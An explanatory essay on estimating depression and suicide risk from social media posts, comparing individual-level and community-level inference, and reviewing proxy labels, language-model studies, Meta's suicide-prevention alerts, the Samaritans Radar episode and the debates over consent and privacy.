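# Inferring mental health from social media posts: individual users, whole communities and the ethics of each

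## How mental health is inferred from posts, for a person and for a community

Mental health inference from social media uses software to estimate from people's posts whether they are depressed, anxious, suicidal or at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers began using machine learning for this on a serious scale around 2013, mostly with posts from Twitter (now X) and Reddit, a site made up of separate topic forums. The approach appeals to researchers because official surveys of mental health are slow and coarse, many people with depression never get treatment, and new public posts appear every day at no cost to the researcher.

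Individual-level inference means estimating the mental state of one identifiable account holder from their posts. Community-level inference means estimating a single figure or label for a whole group, such as a county's average depression score.

Software estimates the mental health of a person or a community by measuring how closely their posts resemble those of other people, whom researchers have already sorted into depressed and not depressed. Neither estimate is a diagnosis, which a clinician makes by examining a patient. The quality of an estimate depends on what goes into the model and on how the researchers did the sorting.

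### What a model learns from

*Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013), an early study, recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 90 cents each to fill in two depression questionnaires and answer questions about their history. Of the 1,583 who finished, 637 also shared their Twitter names. The researchers dropped people who answered carelessly or whose dates did not fit, which left 476. They then collected a year of each person's posts, more than two million in total. For those who scored as depressed, the year ended on the date they said the depression had begun, because the aim was to predict the illness before its onset.

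The team computed daily measures from each feed. Some tracked the use of emotional terms, pronouns and names of antidepressants. Others covered activity and social connections, such as how much the person posted at night compared with the day, how often they replied to others and how many followers they had. As a group, the people who scored as depressed posted 38% less than the rest and used first-person pronouns 68% more. A program trained on all these measures classified about 70% of people correctly. Always guessing "not depressed" would have been right 64% of the time, so the measures helped predict depression, but not by much.

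Later models mostly stopped relying on measures researchers had picked by hand. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, trace the shift from simple word features to neural networks and then to large language models, which process a whole text with its word order and context. A word count scores "I am sad" and "I am not sad" almost alike, but a language model usually scores them differently. One advantage of the older methods was that researchers could look up which features had affected the score.

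### Three stand-ins for a diagnosis

Training requires labeled examples, and the best label, a clinician's diagnosis, is hard to get. De Choudhury (2025) explains in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* that patients are difficult to recruit, clinical partnerships take time, and approaching vulnerable people raises its own privacy problems. Researchers therefore use a substitute, usually one of three.

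One way to label people for a model is a screening questionnaire, which indicates the risk of a disorder but does not diagnose it. The main one in the 2013 study by De Choudhury and colleagues asks 20 questions about the past week and gives a score from 0 to 60. The lowest standard cut-off for depression, 16, tends to include many people who are not depressed, so the researchers chose 22, which put 171 people in the depressed group and 305 in the comparison group. A different cut-off would have trained the model on a somewhat different definition of depression. The sample is also a little unclear, because the paper describes all 476 people as having reported a diagnosis of depression, apparently including the 305 in the comparison group.

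Another substitute is a diagnosis that users report about themselves in a public post, which is easy to collect for large numbers of people. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) includes in its review a 2018 dataset of 385,476 Reddit users, of whom roughly 49,500 had stated a diagnosis of one of nine conditions. But nobody can confirm such statements, as Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026) point out in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*. The method also gives everything a person wrote the same label, although mental states change over time.

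The easiest substitute for a diagnosis is membership of a support forum. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) drew a "clinical" group from people who posted in ten forums on subjects such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and a control group from ten forums on subjects such as books, cooking and travel. But people in the control group may also have depression, and someone in a depression forum may be asking on behalf of a son or a wife (Reddit has a forum specifically for the partners of depressed people). Sometimes a forum's name is used in place of an illness. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in mental health, the model receives sixteen posts by one user and must pick the "mental disorder" that fits best from five options. Two of the options, SuicideWatch and offmychest, are the names of Reddit forums.

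De Choudhury reports that her team trained models on three substitutes for clinical assessment and tested them on patients whom clinicians had assessed. The models did well on data like their training data and poorly on the patients. That is a good reason to distrust headline accuracy figures in this field, because a high score for a model trained on forum membership mostly shows that it can recognise forum members.

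### What general language models do in 2026

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model tends to miss people with a condition or flag people without it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Flagging more people usually raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The chance that a flagged person has the condition also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has it. When few people have the condition, even a model with high sensitivity and specificity can flag more people without it than with it.

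Until recently, every new task needed its own labelled posts and its own training. Now a researcher can ask a general language model in ordinary words. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, asked nine models, without giving examples, which of eight emotions associated with depression appeared in a Reddit post. The best, which was small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, scored 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.80 for the best model trained for the task.

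Special training may not help models assess suicide risk. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from a Reddit crisis forum, and a psychiatrist rated each on a four-level scale. General models given a prompt with the clinical criteria for each level scored 0.56, against 0.40 for the best commercial tool for moderating harmful content. Further training on labelled posts did not improve on the prompt. The same psychiatrist wrote the scale, the ratings and the prompt, so some of the models' agreement with the ratings may reflect one clinician's judgement. Two colleagues re-rated 20 of the posts and never differed from the first ratings by more than one level, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

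General models also tend to overrate severity. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, asked three of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to rate the severity of depression in Reddit posts. When asked directly, they rated between 47% and 77% of posts above the reference label. When the two larger models reasoned step by step first, they overrated far less but underrated more of the severe posts. On one set of posts, DeepSeek's model underrated 16 of the 56 severe posts when it answered directly and 42 when it reasoned first.

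The same approach can target a person's questionnaire score. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the transcript of a user's conversation with an AI therapist, along with a few examples whose scores clinicians had verified, and asked for that user's score on a nine-question depression scale. These were chats, not public posts, so the result might not carry over. But a small change of wording would aim the prompt at someone's posting history, and this kind of inference used to require a research team and a labelled dataset.

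### Post, person and community

Studies so far differ in whether they score a post or its author. Some produce a post-level score, a risk score for a single post. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026), for example, is an entry to a contest in which software must assign each Reddit post one of four levels, from no explicit mention of suicide to a past or recent attempt. Others score the author. In the eRisk contests, which Chen contrasts with this post-by-post work, software fills in a depression questionnaire from a user's whole posting history.

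Scores for individual posts can also reveal the mental health of the people who wrote them. Krishnan and colleagues note that a rating on a clinical suicide scale describes the author's risk, even when the rater sees only one message. Every post also has a username, so anyone who adds up the scores under one name is making an inference about an individual. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) built a depression index from scored tweets and presented it as safer for privacy because they made predictions about posts instead of individuals. But they also defined a version of the index for a single user and used it to compare men with women.

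"Community" has two meanings in this literature. A place-based community is the people who live in a particular area, such as a county. Researchers usually locate an account using coordinates attached to its posts or the location in its profile. An online community is a group of people who share a forum or interact with each other online.

Forum users choose to post in their community, but researchers define some other online communities through analysis alone. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to find clusters of Twitter users who retweeted one another, then named the clusters. A person could belong to one without knowing it.

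Estimates for places are easier to check than estimates for online communities. Governments and polling firms survey places, so a researcher can compare a county or state estimate with an outside figure. No one surveys a cluster of retweeters, so estimates for online communities have to rely on indirect evidence.

### Four routes to a community figure

The most direct way to estimate a community's mental health is to score each person and average the scores. Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2023) did this for US counties in *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*. They scored about two million Twitter users for depression and anxiety each week, and reweighted the sample so that it more closely resembled each county's population.

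Researchers can instead pool the language of a whole community and predict a mental health figure for it without scoring individuals. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018) did this for 2,710 US counties, with at least 100,000 words of tweets from each, and compared the predicted stress with county survey figures.

Researchers can also score posts one by one and count them. De Choudhury and colleagues' 2013 index measured how far the number of depressive posts on a given day was above or below its recent average, then subtracted the same quantity for all other posts. Across US states, the index correlated at 0.51 with official depression rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gulino and Petrucci did something similar month by month for four Reddit forums, using nearly 470,000 posts.

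The newest method is to question a community-tuned model, a language model further trained on a community's posts to write and answer as the community would. Chu and colleagues gave a screening questionnaire for eating disorders to such models, rather than to community members, and compared the answers across communities.

Averaging scores over people lets researchers choose how much weight each person gets, whereas counting posts gives someone who posts fifty times a day fifty times the weight of someone who posts once. Even an accurate count can reveal little about a community's mental health. Gulino and Petrucci found that about 43% of posts in the depression forum reached their "severe" band, against about 3% in the anxiety forum, but a forum about depression will attract depressive posts however its members are doing. Researchers would need to survey the members to find out how many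 are ill.

### Consent, and the proposal to change the unit

Critics of individual-level inference are most troubled that it usually happens without informed consent, meaning advance agreement from someone who understands how their data will be used. Even the 2013 depression study, a careful early example, fell slightly short of this. Its volunteers chose to share their Twitter names and agreed to anonymous analysis by a computer program, but the researchers described the questionnaires to them as measures of behaviour and did not mention that they screened for depression. Most people in the Reddit datasets had no such choice, because researchers collected whatever was public.

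Some researchers, including Chu and colleagues, propose estimating the mental health of a community rather than of individual users. Does this remove the ethical problems or only change them?

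## The case for inferring the state of individual users

A county's average depression score can help a health department decide where to open a clinic, but the department can't use it to identify the particular people who need help. That is the main reason to keep estimating the mental state of individual users, despite the attractions of community estimates.

### The argument from early help

De Choudhury notes that most Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness get too little treatment or none, and that Black and Hispanic Americans are significantly less likely than other groups to get therapy. Software that analyses social media posts could identify people who need help but haven't sought it. It may also identify them early. From new mothers' social media activity during pregnancy, her team was able to predict how their behaviour would change after the birth, which in principle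 leaves months to offer support.

Friends and relatives don't reliably get help to people at risk of suicide. Without software, somebody gets worried and calls a hotline or the police, and officers go to check. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, Toomey, a law professor who once worked for the police at Cornell University, calls this "a crapshoot". Friends may not notice anything, or may notice and not want to get involved, and a person in crisis may already have driven them away. People also hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. Some police visits are false alarms, made because a student forgot to phone home. Toomey concludes that an algorithm doesn't need to be very good to be an improvement.

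There is some evidence that friends miss warning signs. Facebook's engineers write in *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) that users never reported many posts expressing suicidal thoughts, or reported them too late. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020), by Mosseri, the head of Facebook-owned Instagram, gives a figure for August to October 2020. Software detected more than 80% of the US accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services in that period. Friends might have reported some of the same posts soon afterwards, so the figure doesn't show how many people would otherwise have gone without help.

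Some signs may also be invisible to friends. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts* compared two models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One predicted suicide risk directly from posts and scored about 0.61. The other first estimated personality, social stresses and psychiatric disorders, and scored between 0.69 and 0.76. Its predictions seemed to draw on a wide range of content instead of explicit mentions of suicide. These scores are well short of reliable, but a friend reading the same posts would probably have noticed nothing.

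Supporters also appeal to beneficence, the duty to do good, which Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) apply to suicide prevention on social media. It is hard to justify a company doing nothing when it can see that someone is in danger and could help.

A less ambitious case for individual inference concerns patients who want to be observed. A therapist usually has to rely on what a patient remembers about the past few weeks, whereas posts are dated and written in the moment. De Choudhury's team combined social media with data from wearable sensors and phones for 750 people, who contributed over 300,000 Facebook posts. The team's predictions correlated modestly, at 0.3 to 0.4, with the mood, stress and anxiety that participants reported. But the therapist can ask the patient whether a week that looks bad really was, and a patient who chooses to share such a record has consented to its use. Critics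 of individual-level inference have much less to object to here than when a company scans everyone.

### How Facebook's system works

Facebook (now Meta) made the best-known attempt to act on the argument. It had let users report worrying posts for years, and in 2017 it began using software to look for such posts.

The engineers first tried a list of key phrases, which failed because people use the same words in jokes and exaggeration. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on posts that friends had reported, using the decisions of the company's reviewers as labels. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), there were very few real examples of suicidal expression compared with ordinary Facebook posts, and the team did much better when it took its negative examples from posts that users had reported and reviewers had then cleared.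 Many of these were overblown complaints about things like homework, so the classifier had to learn to tell serious posts from ones that merely sounded serious.

The first version of Facebook's software split the text of a post into chunks of varying length and weighted each chunk by how much more often it appeared in the serious examples than in the others. A second classifier scored the comments underneath. Friends tended to ask where the person was when reviewers had judged the danger to be immediate, whereas they offered to listen under less urgent posts. Facebook later added neural networks, which can treat words with similar meanings alike. Another program combined all these scores with details such as the hour and the day of the week, because experts had told the company that suicidal thoughts are common in the early morning and on Sundays. Text accounted for about 80% of the weight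 in the best version.

If the final score is high enough, the post goes to a trained reviewer, who decides whether its author is at risk. Posts that users report go through the same review. If the reviewer thinks someone is at risk, that person sees helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger looks imminent, staff may contact the local authorities, who carry out a "wellness check", usually a visit by police or other first responders. Meta's current safety page, *Suicide prevention*, describes essentially the same process for Facebook and Instagram.

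### What the company counts and what it keeps back

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) reported that software detection had led to over 100 wellness checks in a month, and Card gave a running total of over 1,000 by September 2018. Later that year, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told WHYY for *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* that there had been 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year, or about ten a day. The last two figures seem hard to reconcile. Perhaps Card counted checks and Davis counted reports, but nobody outside the company can tell.

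Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) gives the newest total, over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025. This appears to include posts that users reported as well as posts that software found, so it doesn't show that the software now leads to five times as many referrals as before.

These figures all count what the company did and don't show what happened next. Facebook wouldn't tell WHYY how accurate the system was or how many of the 3,500 cases were real emergencies. The London Economic reported that researchers had also pointed to missing information about the reviewers' credentials and the outcomes of the emergency calls. Marks, a doctor and legal scholar who is the system's most persistent critic, adds in *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* (2018) that nobody outside the company knows how often a check ends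 with someone in hospital against their will. Meta's current safety page still gives no error rates or outcomes.

Davis's explanation was that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason to keep the model's features secret, but not to leave out the outcomes, because knowing what fraction of last year's checks found a person in danger wouldn't help anyone evade the software.

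### Scoring posts, then finding people

Facebook has long maintained that it scores content, not people. In CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* (2019), a spokesperson says the technology doesn't measure anyone's overall suicide risk or anything about their mental health. One of the engineers told Card, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis."

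Kennedy and Ramirez report in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence* that Facebook decided for privacy reasons not to use features tied to the individual user, such as their past behaviour. The company also undertook to delete within 30 days any score too low to need review. It therefore doesn't seem to keep a running estimate of each user's state of mind, and most posts just receive a score of their own that no human sees.

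The claim stops being true when a reviewer opens the post. According to Card, the reviewer determines "if the person is at risk", which is an inference about an individual, however the software found the post. Facebook then shows the helpline numbers to that person's account. If it calls the police, it has to work out who wrote the post and where they are. Davis told WHYY that the company also uses AI to pull together information on a user's location.

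Supporters of individual inference shouldn't be embarrassed that Facebook's system judges individuals, because its purpose is to reach a person. But it also means Facebook can't use the distinction between individuals and communities to avoid the questions people would ask of any other system that does so.

### More history or less prediction

Critics of Facebook's secrecy drew opposite lessons from it. In *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (February 2019), the biostatistician Barnett and the psychiatrist Torous described a tension in suicide prevention between evidence-based care and innovation. They praised Facebook's ambition but wanted its suicide prevention system to meet the standards of clinical research, including outside expert review and informed consent. They also wanted the system to learn more about each user.

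Marks described this second proposal, and argued against it, in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More*. Facebook compares a post with posts by other users, which Barnett and Torous blamed for many of the system's mistakes. They suggested training a separate model on each user's past posts and comments to track changes in that person's risk. A sentence that is alarming from one person may be normal for another, and a model trained on their history could in theory recognize the difference. Barnett and Torous accepted that this would only work for people who had used Facebook long enough to have a history.

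Marks replied that they had misdiagnosed the problem. A hospital researcher who finds a worrying sentence in a medical record can read on to see whether the patient later attempted suicide, but Facebook knows only that a friend reported the post and that a reviewer took it seriously. Its software therefore learns to predict what reviewers will do, and a longer history of posts doesn't fix that. Marks also pointed out that many people attempt suicide on impulse, with no earlier signs for a personal model to pick up. The proposal would also require Facebook to keep a permanent mental health profile of every user, which could leak or which the company could sell.

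Marks is right about the labels, and that is the more important point. De Choudhury's models, trained on substitutes for a diagnosis, had the same weakness. But Barnett and Torous were probably right that a person's history contains useful information. In one of De Choudhury's Reddit studies, changes in how people wrote, such as more focus on themselves and less contact with others, helped a model predict who would go on to discuss suicidal thoughts. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Marks could fairly answer that the model predicted what people would write, not what they would do.

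The two sides also differed on how much Facebook should do in the meantime. Marks would limit monitoring to a few situations, such as live broadcasts of suicide attempts. Toomey rejects this limit and also would not ask for users' permission, arguing that people who refused would probably be more at risk than those who agreed. That argument is plausible, though Toomey admits that the evidence could go either way, but it does not answer the objection about consent.

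### Where the system doesn't run

Facebook left the EU out when it extended the system beyond the US in 2017. The Journal reported that in early 2019 Facebook approached the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about bringing the system there. Newstalk's *Data Protection Commission intervened over schools rather extreme facial recognition plan* describes the regulator's concern that Facebook's legal basis for processing the data was unclear.

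Since November 2020 Meta has run a partial version of the software in the EU. It can make posts less visible, or remove them if it is very confident that they break the rules, but it can't pass them to reviewers who could get help to the person. The same limits applied in the UK until April 2022, when Meta began sending posts found there to human reviewers. Meta said then that it did this everywhere except the EU, and its current safety page says only that the technology gets help to people "in many countries". The EU exclusion therefore appears to stand. This is an awkward result for a privacy rule, because the software can hide a distressed person's post but can't alert anyone who might help them.

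### From posts to searches and chats

In 2026 Meta extended individual inference to teenagers' private searches. It announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that Instagram would notify parents if their child repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Instagram already blocked these searches and showed helplines instead. The alerts go only to families who have signed up for parental supervision. They started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and by August they were available worldwide, including in the EU. Meta added Facebook searches on 29 October, according to *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026).

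In July Meta also began alerting parents when teenagers refer to hurting themselves, even indirectly, in conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. A dedicated AI system looks for these chats, and a person reviews each one before an alert goes out. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) also reported that Meta plans to contact emergency services when a teenager's or an adult's conversation suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

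Neither kind of alert is based on posts. Friends don't see what someone types into a search box, so they can't notice a warning sign there, which makes the case for using software stronger than it is for posts. But people who post have chosen an audience, while someone who types a question to a chatbot at night may be trying to avoid one. Meta also can't say that it is only scoring content, because the alert tells a parent about a named child.

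Meta accepts that it will sometimes worry parents without cause, and calls this the right starting point. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, disagreed about the search alerts, calling the announcement "clumsy" and "fraught with risk", according to DESIblitz. Much depends on the parent, since an alert could start a conversation that should have happened months ago or tell the person the teenager was most afraid of telling.

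### Whether help follows

Supporters of individual inference mostly accept that identifying people helps them only if something useful follows. Kennedy and Ramirez open their chapter with a 2020 case in which a man's friend noticed in time and repeatedly flagged his livestream to Facebook, without success. The friend then called the local authorities, who arrived too late.

The risk of intervening also depends on the kind of help offered. Kennedy and Ramirez distinguish "soft touch" responses, such as showing someone a helpline number that they can ignore, from "hard touch" responses, such as a police visit. A mistaken helpline message briefly irritates the user, but a mistaken police visit can do far more harm. Marks has collected cases, not all connected with Facebook, in which police used lethal force against the person they had come to check on. In countries where attempted suicide is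 a crime, a check could also lead to prosecution. Even a visit that ends in hospital may not help in the long run, because people are at high risk of suicide shortly after discharge. Toomey knew of no dangerous escalation in the checks made by the Cornell police, but one campus force is a small sample.

There is a good case for inferring a user's state to offer resources, or to share data with a therapist at the patient's request. The case for sending police depends on numbers that Meta hasn't published. Toomey, who calls the system "magnificent", wants data on actual suicide outcomes as much as Marks does, and writes, "I have no idea how effective the algorithm is at the moment." To find out, Meta could follow up a sample of its 19,000 referrals, or compare UK suicide rates before and after April 2022. That comparison would be crude, since suicides are rare and many other things changed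 in those years, but it would be a better guide to the system's effectiveness than a count of phone calls.

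## The objections from consent and privacy

Even if Meta could show that its referrals save lives, it would still be scanning people's posts without their consent. Critics of individual-level inference say that a public post isn't consent to a psychiatric estimate, that hardly anyone asks for permission, and that the estimate may reach someone who will use it against the person who posted. British Twitter users had raised all of these objections by 2014, when a charity tried a similar system three years before Facebook did.

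### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, which runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar on 29 October 2014 to give people a second chance to notice a friend's worrying tweet. By Samaritans' own account, the software compared the tweets of people a subscriber followed with a list of keywords and phrases. When a tweet matched, the subscriber got an email that flagged it and linked to advice on offering support. Nobody asked the people being followed for consent, and Responsible Data (2016) notes in a case study of Radar that the charity assured subscribers on its website that those people wouldn't be notified.

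The charity based Radar on a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. Each email implied that a particular tweet came from someone in danger, but an association between rates doesn't show that.

Many objectors were people with mental health problems who used Twitter to support one another. They complained about the lack of consent, feared that people would censor themselves, and pointed out that bullies could sign up for the tool as easily as friends could. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* described a tool for "stalkers and trolls" that had alarmed the people it was meant to help.

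Samaritans first offered an opt-out list. On 4 November it defended Radar in a statement quoted in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar*, a post by a critic of the scheme on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs. The charity said that it wasn't legally responsible for the data, that the tweets were public, and that the law would probably make an exception because lives were at stake. The critic replied that an organisation can hardly run an opt-out list for data it doesn't control, and that Samaritans could have asked people whether they wanted to be monitored.

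The charity suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later "for any stress caused", and admitted it should have consulted more widely. It closed Radar for good in March 2015 and deleted the data. The UK's data protection regulator found that Radar had broken the law, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), which followed a freedom of information request.

Samaritans' most appealing defence was that a subscriber "would have sight of the information anyway", but the plug-in was only useful because subscribers miss tweets. An alert that makes a friend more likely to notice a distressed tweet also makes a bully more likely to notice it. The email also added a judgement that the tweet's writer might be struggling to cope.

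### An estimate the user never gave

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has given the best-known account of why that addition matters. She argues that privacy depends on the setting in which people share information, not on whether the information is secret. Each setting has norms about who may pass on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Telling the employer violates the patient's privacy even if many other people already know.

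Someone who complains on Twitter about another sleepless night accepts that strangers may read the complaint. An estimate that this person is probably depressed is a different kind of information, and it may go to different people. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya, in *Privacy in Public?*, argue that users may accept that each tweet is public without knowing what their tweets reveal together, or wanting that published. They cite a 2013 study that used the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers to predict sexual orientation with 88% accuracy. SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health*, a legal article, calls this kind of analysis "second-order processing".

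Users also seem to believe that their posts reveal little about their mood. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 social media users in the UK in 2018. Only 23% of those who answered the question thought that a recent low mood would be evident from their public activity. The software may not work very well on the others, but where it does, it will reveal something they thought they had kept to themselves.

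People draw conclusions from each other's posts all the time, and one of the survey's respondents remarked that friends and family already do this analysis unofficially. Nobody needs permission to think that a friend sounds low, so the objection can't rest on the inference alone. Nissenbaum's account handles this difficulty fairly well, because a friend's worry usually stays among friends. It also suggests that the objection is weak when a user has announced a diagnosis in their profile, and much stronger when software detects depression from habits of wording that no reader would notice.

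Nissenbaum's account is less helpful where norms are unsettled, as they are for research on social media. In such cases, she asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting as well as the old one did. That test could permit a private message with a helpline number, but it is hard to see how it could permit a report to an insurer.

### Asking thousands of people

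Most researchers in this field agree that informed consent is desirable but say they can't get it. *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) advises obtaining it where possible, but says that asking each user isn't feasible in a study of millions of public accounts. *A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar disorder* (2019) makes the same point about seeking consent retrospectively from hundreds or thousands of people.

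Ethics boards don't usually make up for the lack of consent. In the United States, federal rules exempt research on existing public data from full review because it is considered low risk. Researchers are supposed to apply for the exemption, but Benton and colleagues found that practice varied widely between institutions. Even their paper's anonymous reviewers disagreed, with one thinking that data with account names attached might not be exempt and another that health research using only public posts didn't count as human subjects research at all.

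Studies still receive the exemption. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, a 2026 study of Reddit posts, was exempted, although it acknowledges that contributors hadn't explicitly consented and may not expect their words to inform mental health algorithms. The rule is weak because it depends on the data a study starts with. The posts may be harmless and public, but the sensitive information, a psychiatric label attached to an account, doesn't exist until the researchers produce it.

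*A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) puts this gap between ethics committees and social media research first in its list of the field's problems. The second group of problems concerns validity, data and machine learning, and includes bias, privacy and predictions that nobody can explain. The third concerns the consequences for patients, clinicians and others, including the risks of badly designed interventions. According to De Choudhury, who worked on the taxonomy, it recommends that researchers involve the people they make predictions about, disclose and standardise their methods, and consider ethics from the start of a project, including matters that an ethics committee wouldn't raise.

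*A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) covered 129 studies published between 2013 and 2022. Only 39% mentioned an ethics board, and 24% mentioned consent, even if only to explain why it wasn't sought. Only 8% mentioned a plan to share the findings with the people or communities studied. By contrast, 96% explained whom they had included in the data, which other researchers need to know to repeat the experiment. These figures measure what researchers reported, so some may have sought consent or ethical review without saying so.

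Several papers argued that asking for consent would be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no justification for this claim and noted that consent is meant to protect people from coercion. A better argument may be that a message from a stranger saying "our software thinks you may be depressed, may we study you?" would alarm people and would itself give them an estimate they hadn't requested. But this argument applies only to asking after the analysis, and researchers could ask before it.

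Getting consent is impractical in a study of a million accounts, but researchers could study fewer, as De Choudhury and colleagues did in 2013 when they asked volunteers for their Twitter names.

As a compromise for larger studies, Benton and colleagues suggest that researchers post a public statement describing the data and its uses, and let anyone opt out by sending in their account name. This takes little effort and makes the researchers accountable, but most of the people concerned will never see the statement. Radar's opt-out list had the same flaw. It also required Samaritans to keep a record of people who didn't want the charity to hold data about them.

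Some users opt out by deleting their posts. When Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya checked samples of tweets they had collected about the 2020 US presidential election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, and another 4% came from accounts that users had made private or deactivated. The election was contentious, so these rates of removal are probably higher than usual. Still, a researcher who saved the tweets when they appeared has many that users have since withdrawn.

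Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Addendum*, collected about 6.5 million tweets and trained models to distinguish users who tweeted under an autism hashtag from everyone else. Autism isn't a mental illness, but the ethical problem is the same. After publication they revised the paper to say that they had deleted the data and models because they had no explicit consent, and to recommend that other researchers pause such work.

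### Who else might see the estimate

Jaiswal and colleagues were worried about insurers, university admissions offices, employers and governments. In the earlier *A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar disorder*, the researchers declined to publish mental health classifiers because insurance companies could use them to assess applicants. Marks adds that police may use suicide predictions to enter homes without a warrant, and wants companies to treat the predictions as sensitive health data. An alert can also reach the wrong person. Prothro (2025) thinks alerting trusted people could be a safety net, but recalls a young man whose girlfriend had encouraged him by text message to end his life.

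Most of these objections concern possible harm, not harm that mental health research has already done. But data collected in the name of research has been misused before. Ford, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, describe how Danish researchers published the usernames, ages and sexual preferences of 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid in 2016. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained the records of millions of Facebook users through a psychologist who had said he was collecting them for research.

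Benton and colleagues' protocols are mainly designed to prevent leaks of this kind. They advise researchers to:

- store the psychiatric labels separately from the posts, with only an anonymous code connecting them;
- paraphrase sensitive posts in publications, because anyone can find the author by searching for the exact words;
- avoid connecting a person's accounts on different sites, since someone may tweet under their own name and use a pseudonym on a health forum;
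- share data only with researchers who accept the same protections.

These are sensible precautions and probably make accidental exposure much less likely. They don't stop an employer from running its own analysis. Withholding a classifier made some sense in 2019, but general language models can now attempt the task from a prompt, so careful researchers can't do much to stop others from doing it. Protection against insurers and employers has to come mostly from rules about what they may do with such estimates.

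### What people say when asked

Ford and colleagues asked their 183 respondents about a fairly mild use of inference, in which software would analyse Facebook posts for signs of depression so that mental health charities could advertise their services to the right people. Assuming the technique worked well, 60% supported it in general, 44% would consent to having their own posts analysed, and 15% would be comfortable with this happening without their explicit consent.

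The researchers recruited largely through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them think about seeking help. The sample therefore isn't representative, but it includes many of the people such a system would try to identify. News of the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke while the survey was open, which probably made respondents trust Facebook less. Respondents feared that someone would sell or hack the results and that their insurance or credit ratings would suffer. They were even less comfortable with a human reading their posts than with a computer doing so. This is a problem for Facebook's system, which relies on human reviewers to catch software errors.

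Whether people object often depends on how the research is done. Golder, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, reviewed 17 studies and found views ranging from enthusiasm to outright opposition. Many people approved if researchers asked for consent or kept to public platforms, and they generally trusted universities more than companies, the government or the police. In one of the studies, 60% opposed sharing individuals' data with third parties such as governments or companies for research, but only 32% opposed sharing overall numbers. Focus group participants have also preferred aggregated monitoring.

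Newer evidence is thin but doesn't suggest that people have stopped caring about consent and privacy. *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think the social media industry and policymakers should take to improve online safety* reports a December 2023 survey of 43 young people and 22 professionals. Two-thirds of the young people agreed that companies should use AI to identify users at risk of suicide or self-harm. But 37% agreed that companies should not use AI at all to detect risk and intervene, because it is unethical. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least two people agreed with both statements. They may have filled in the form carelessly, or they may have held both views.

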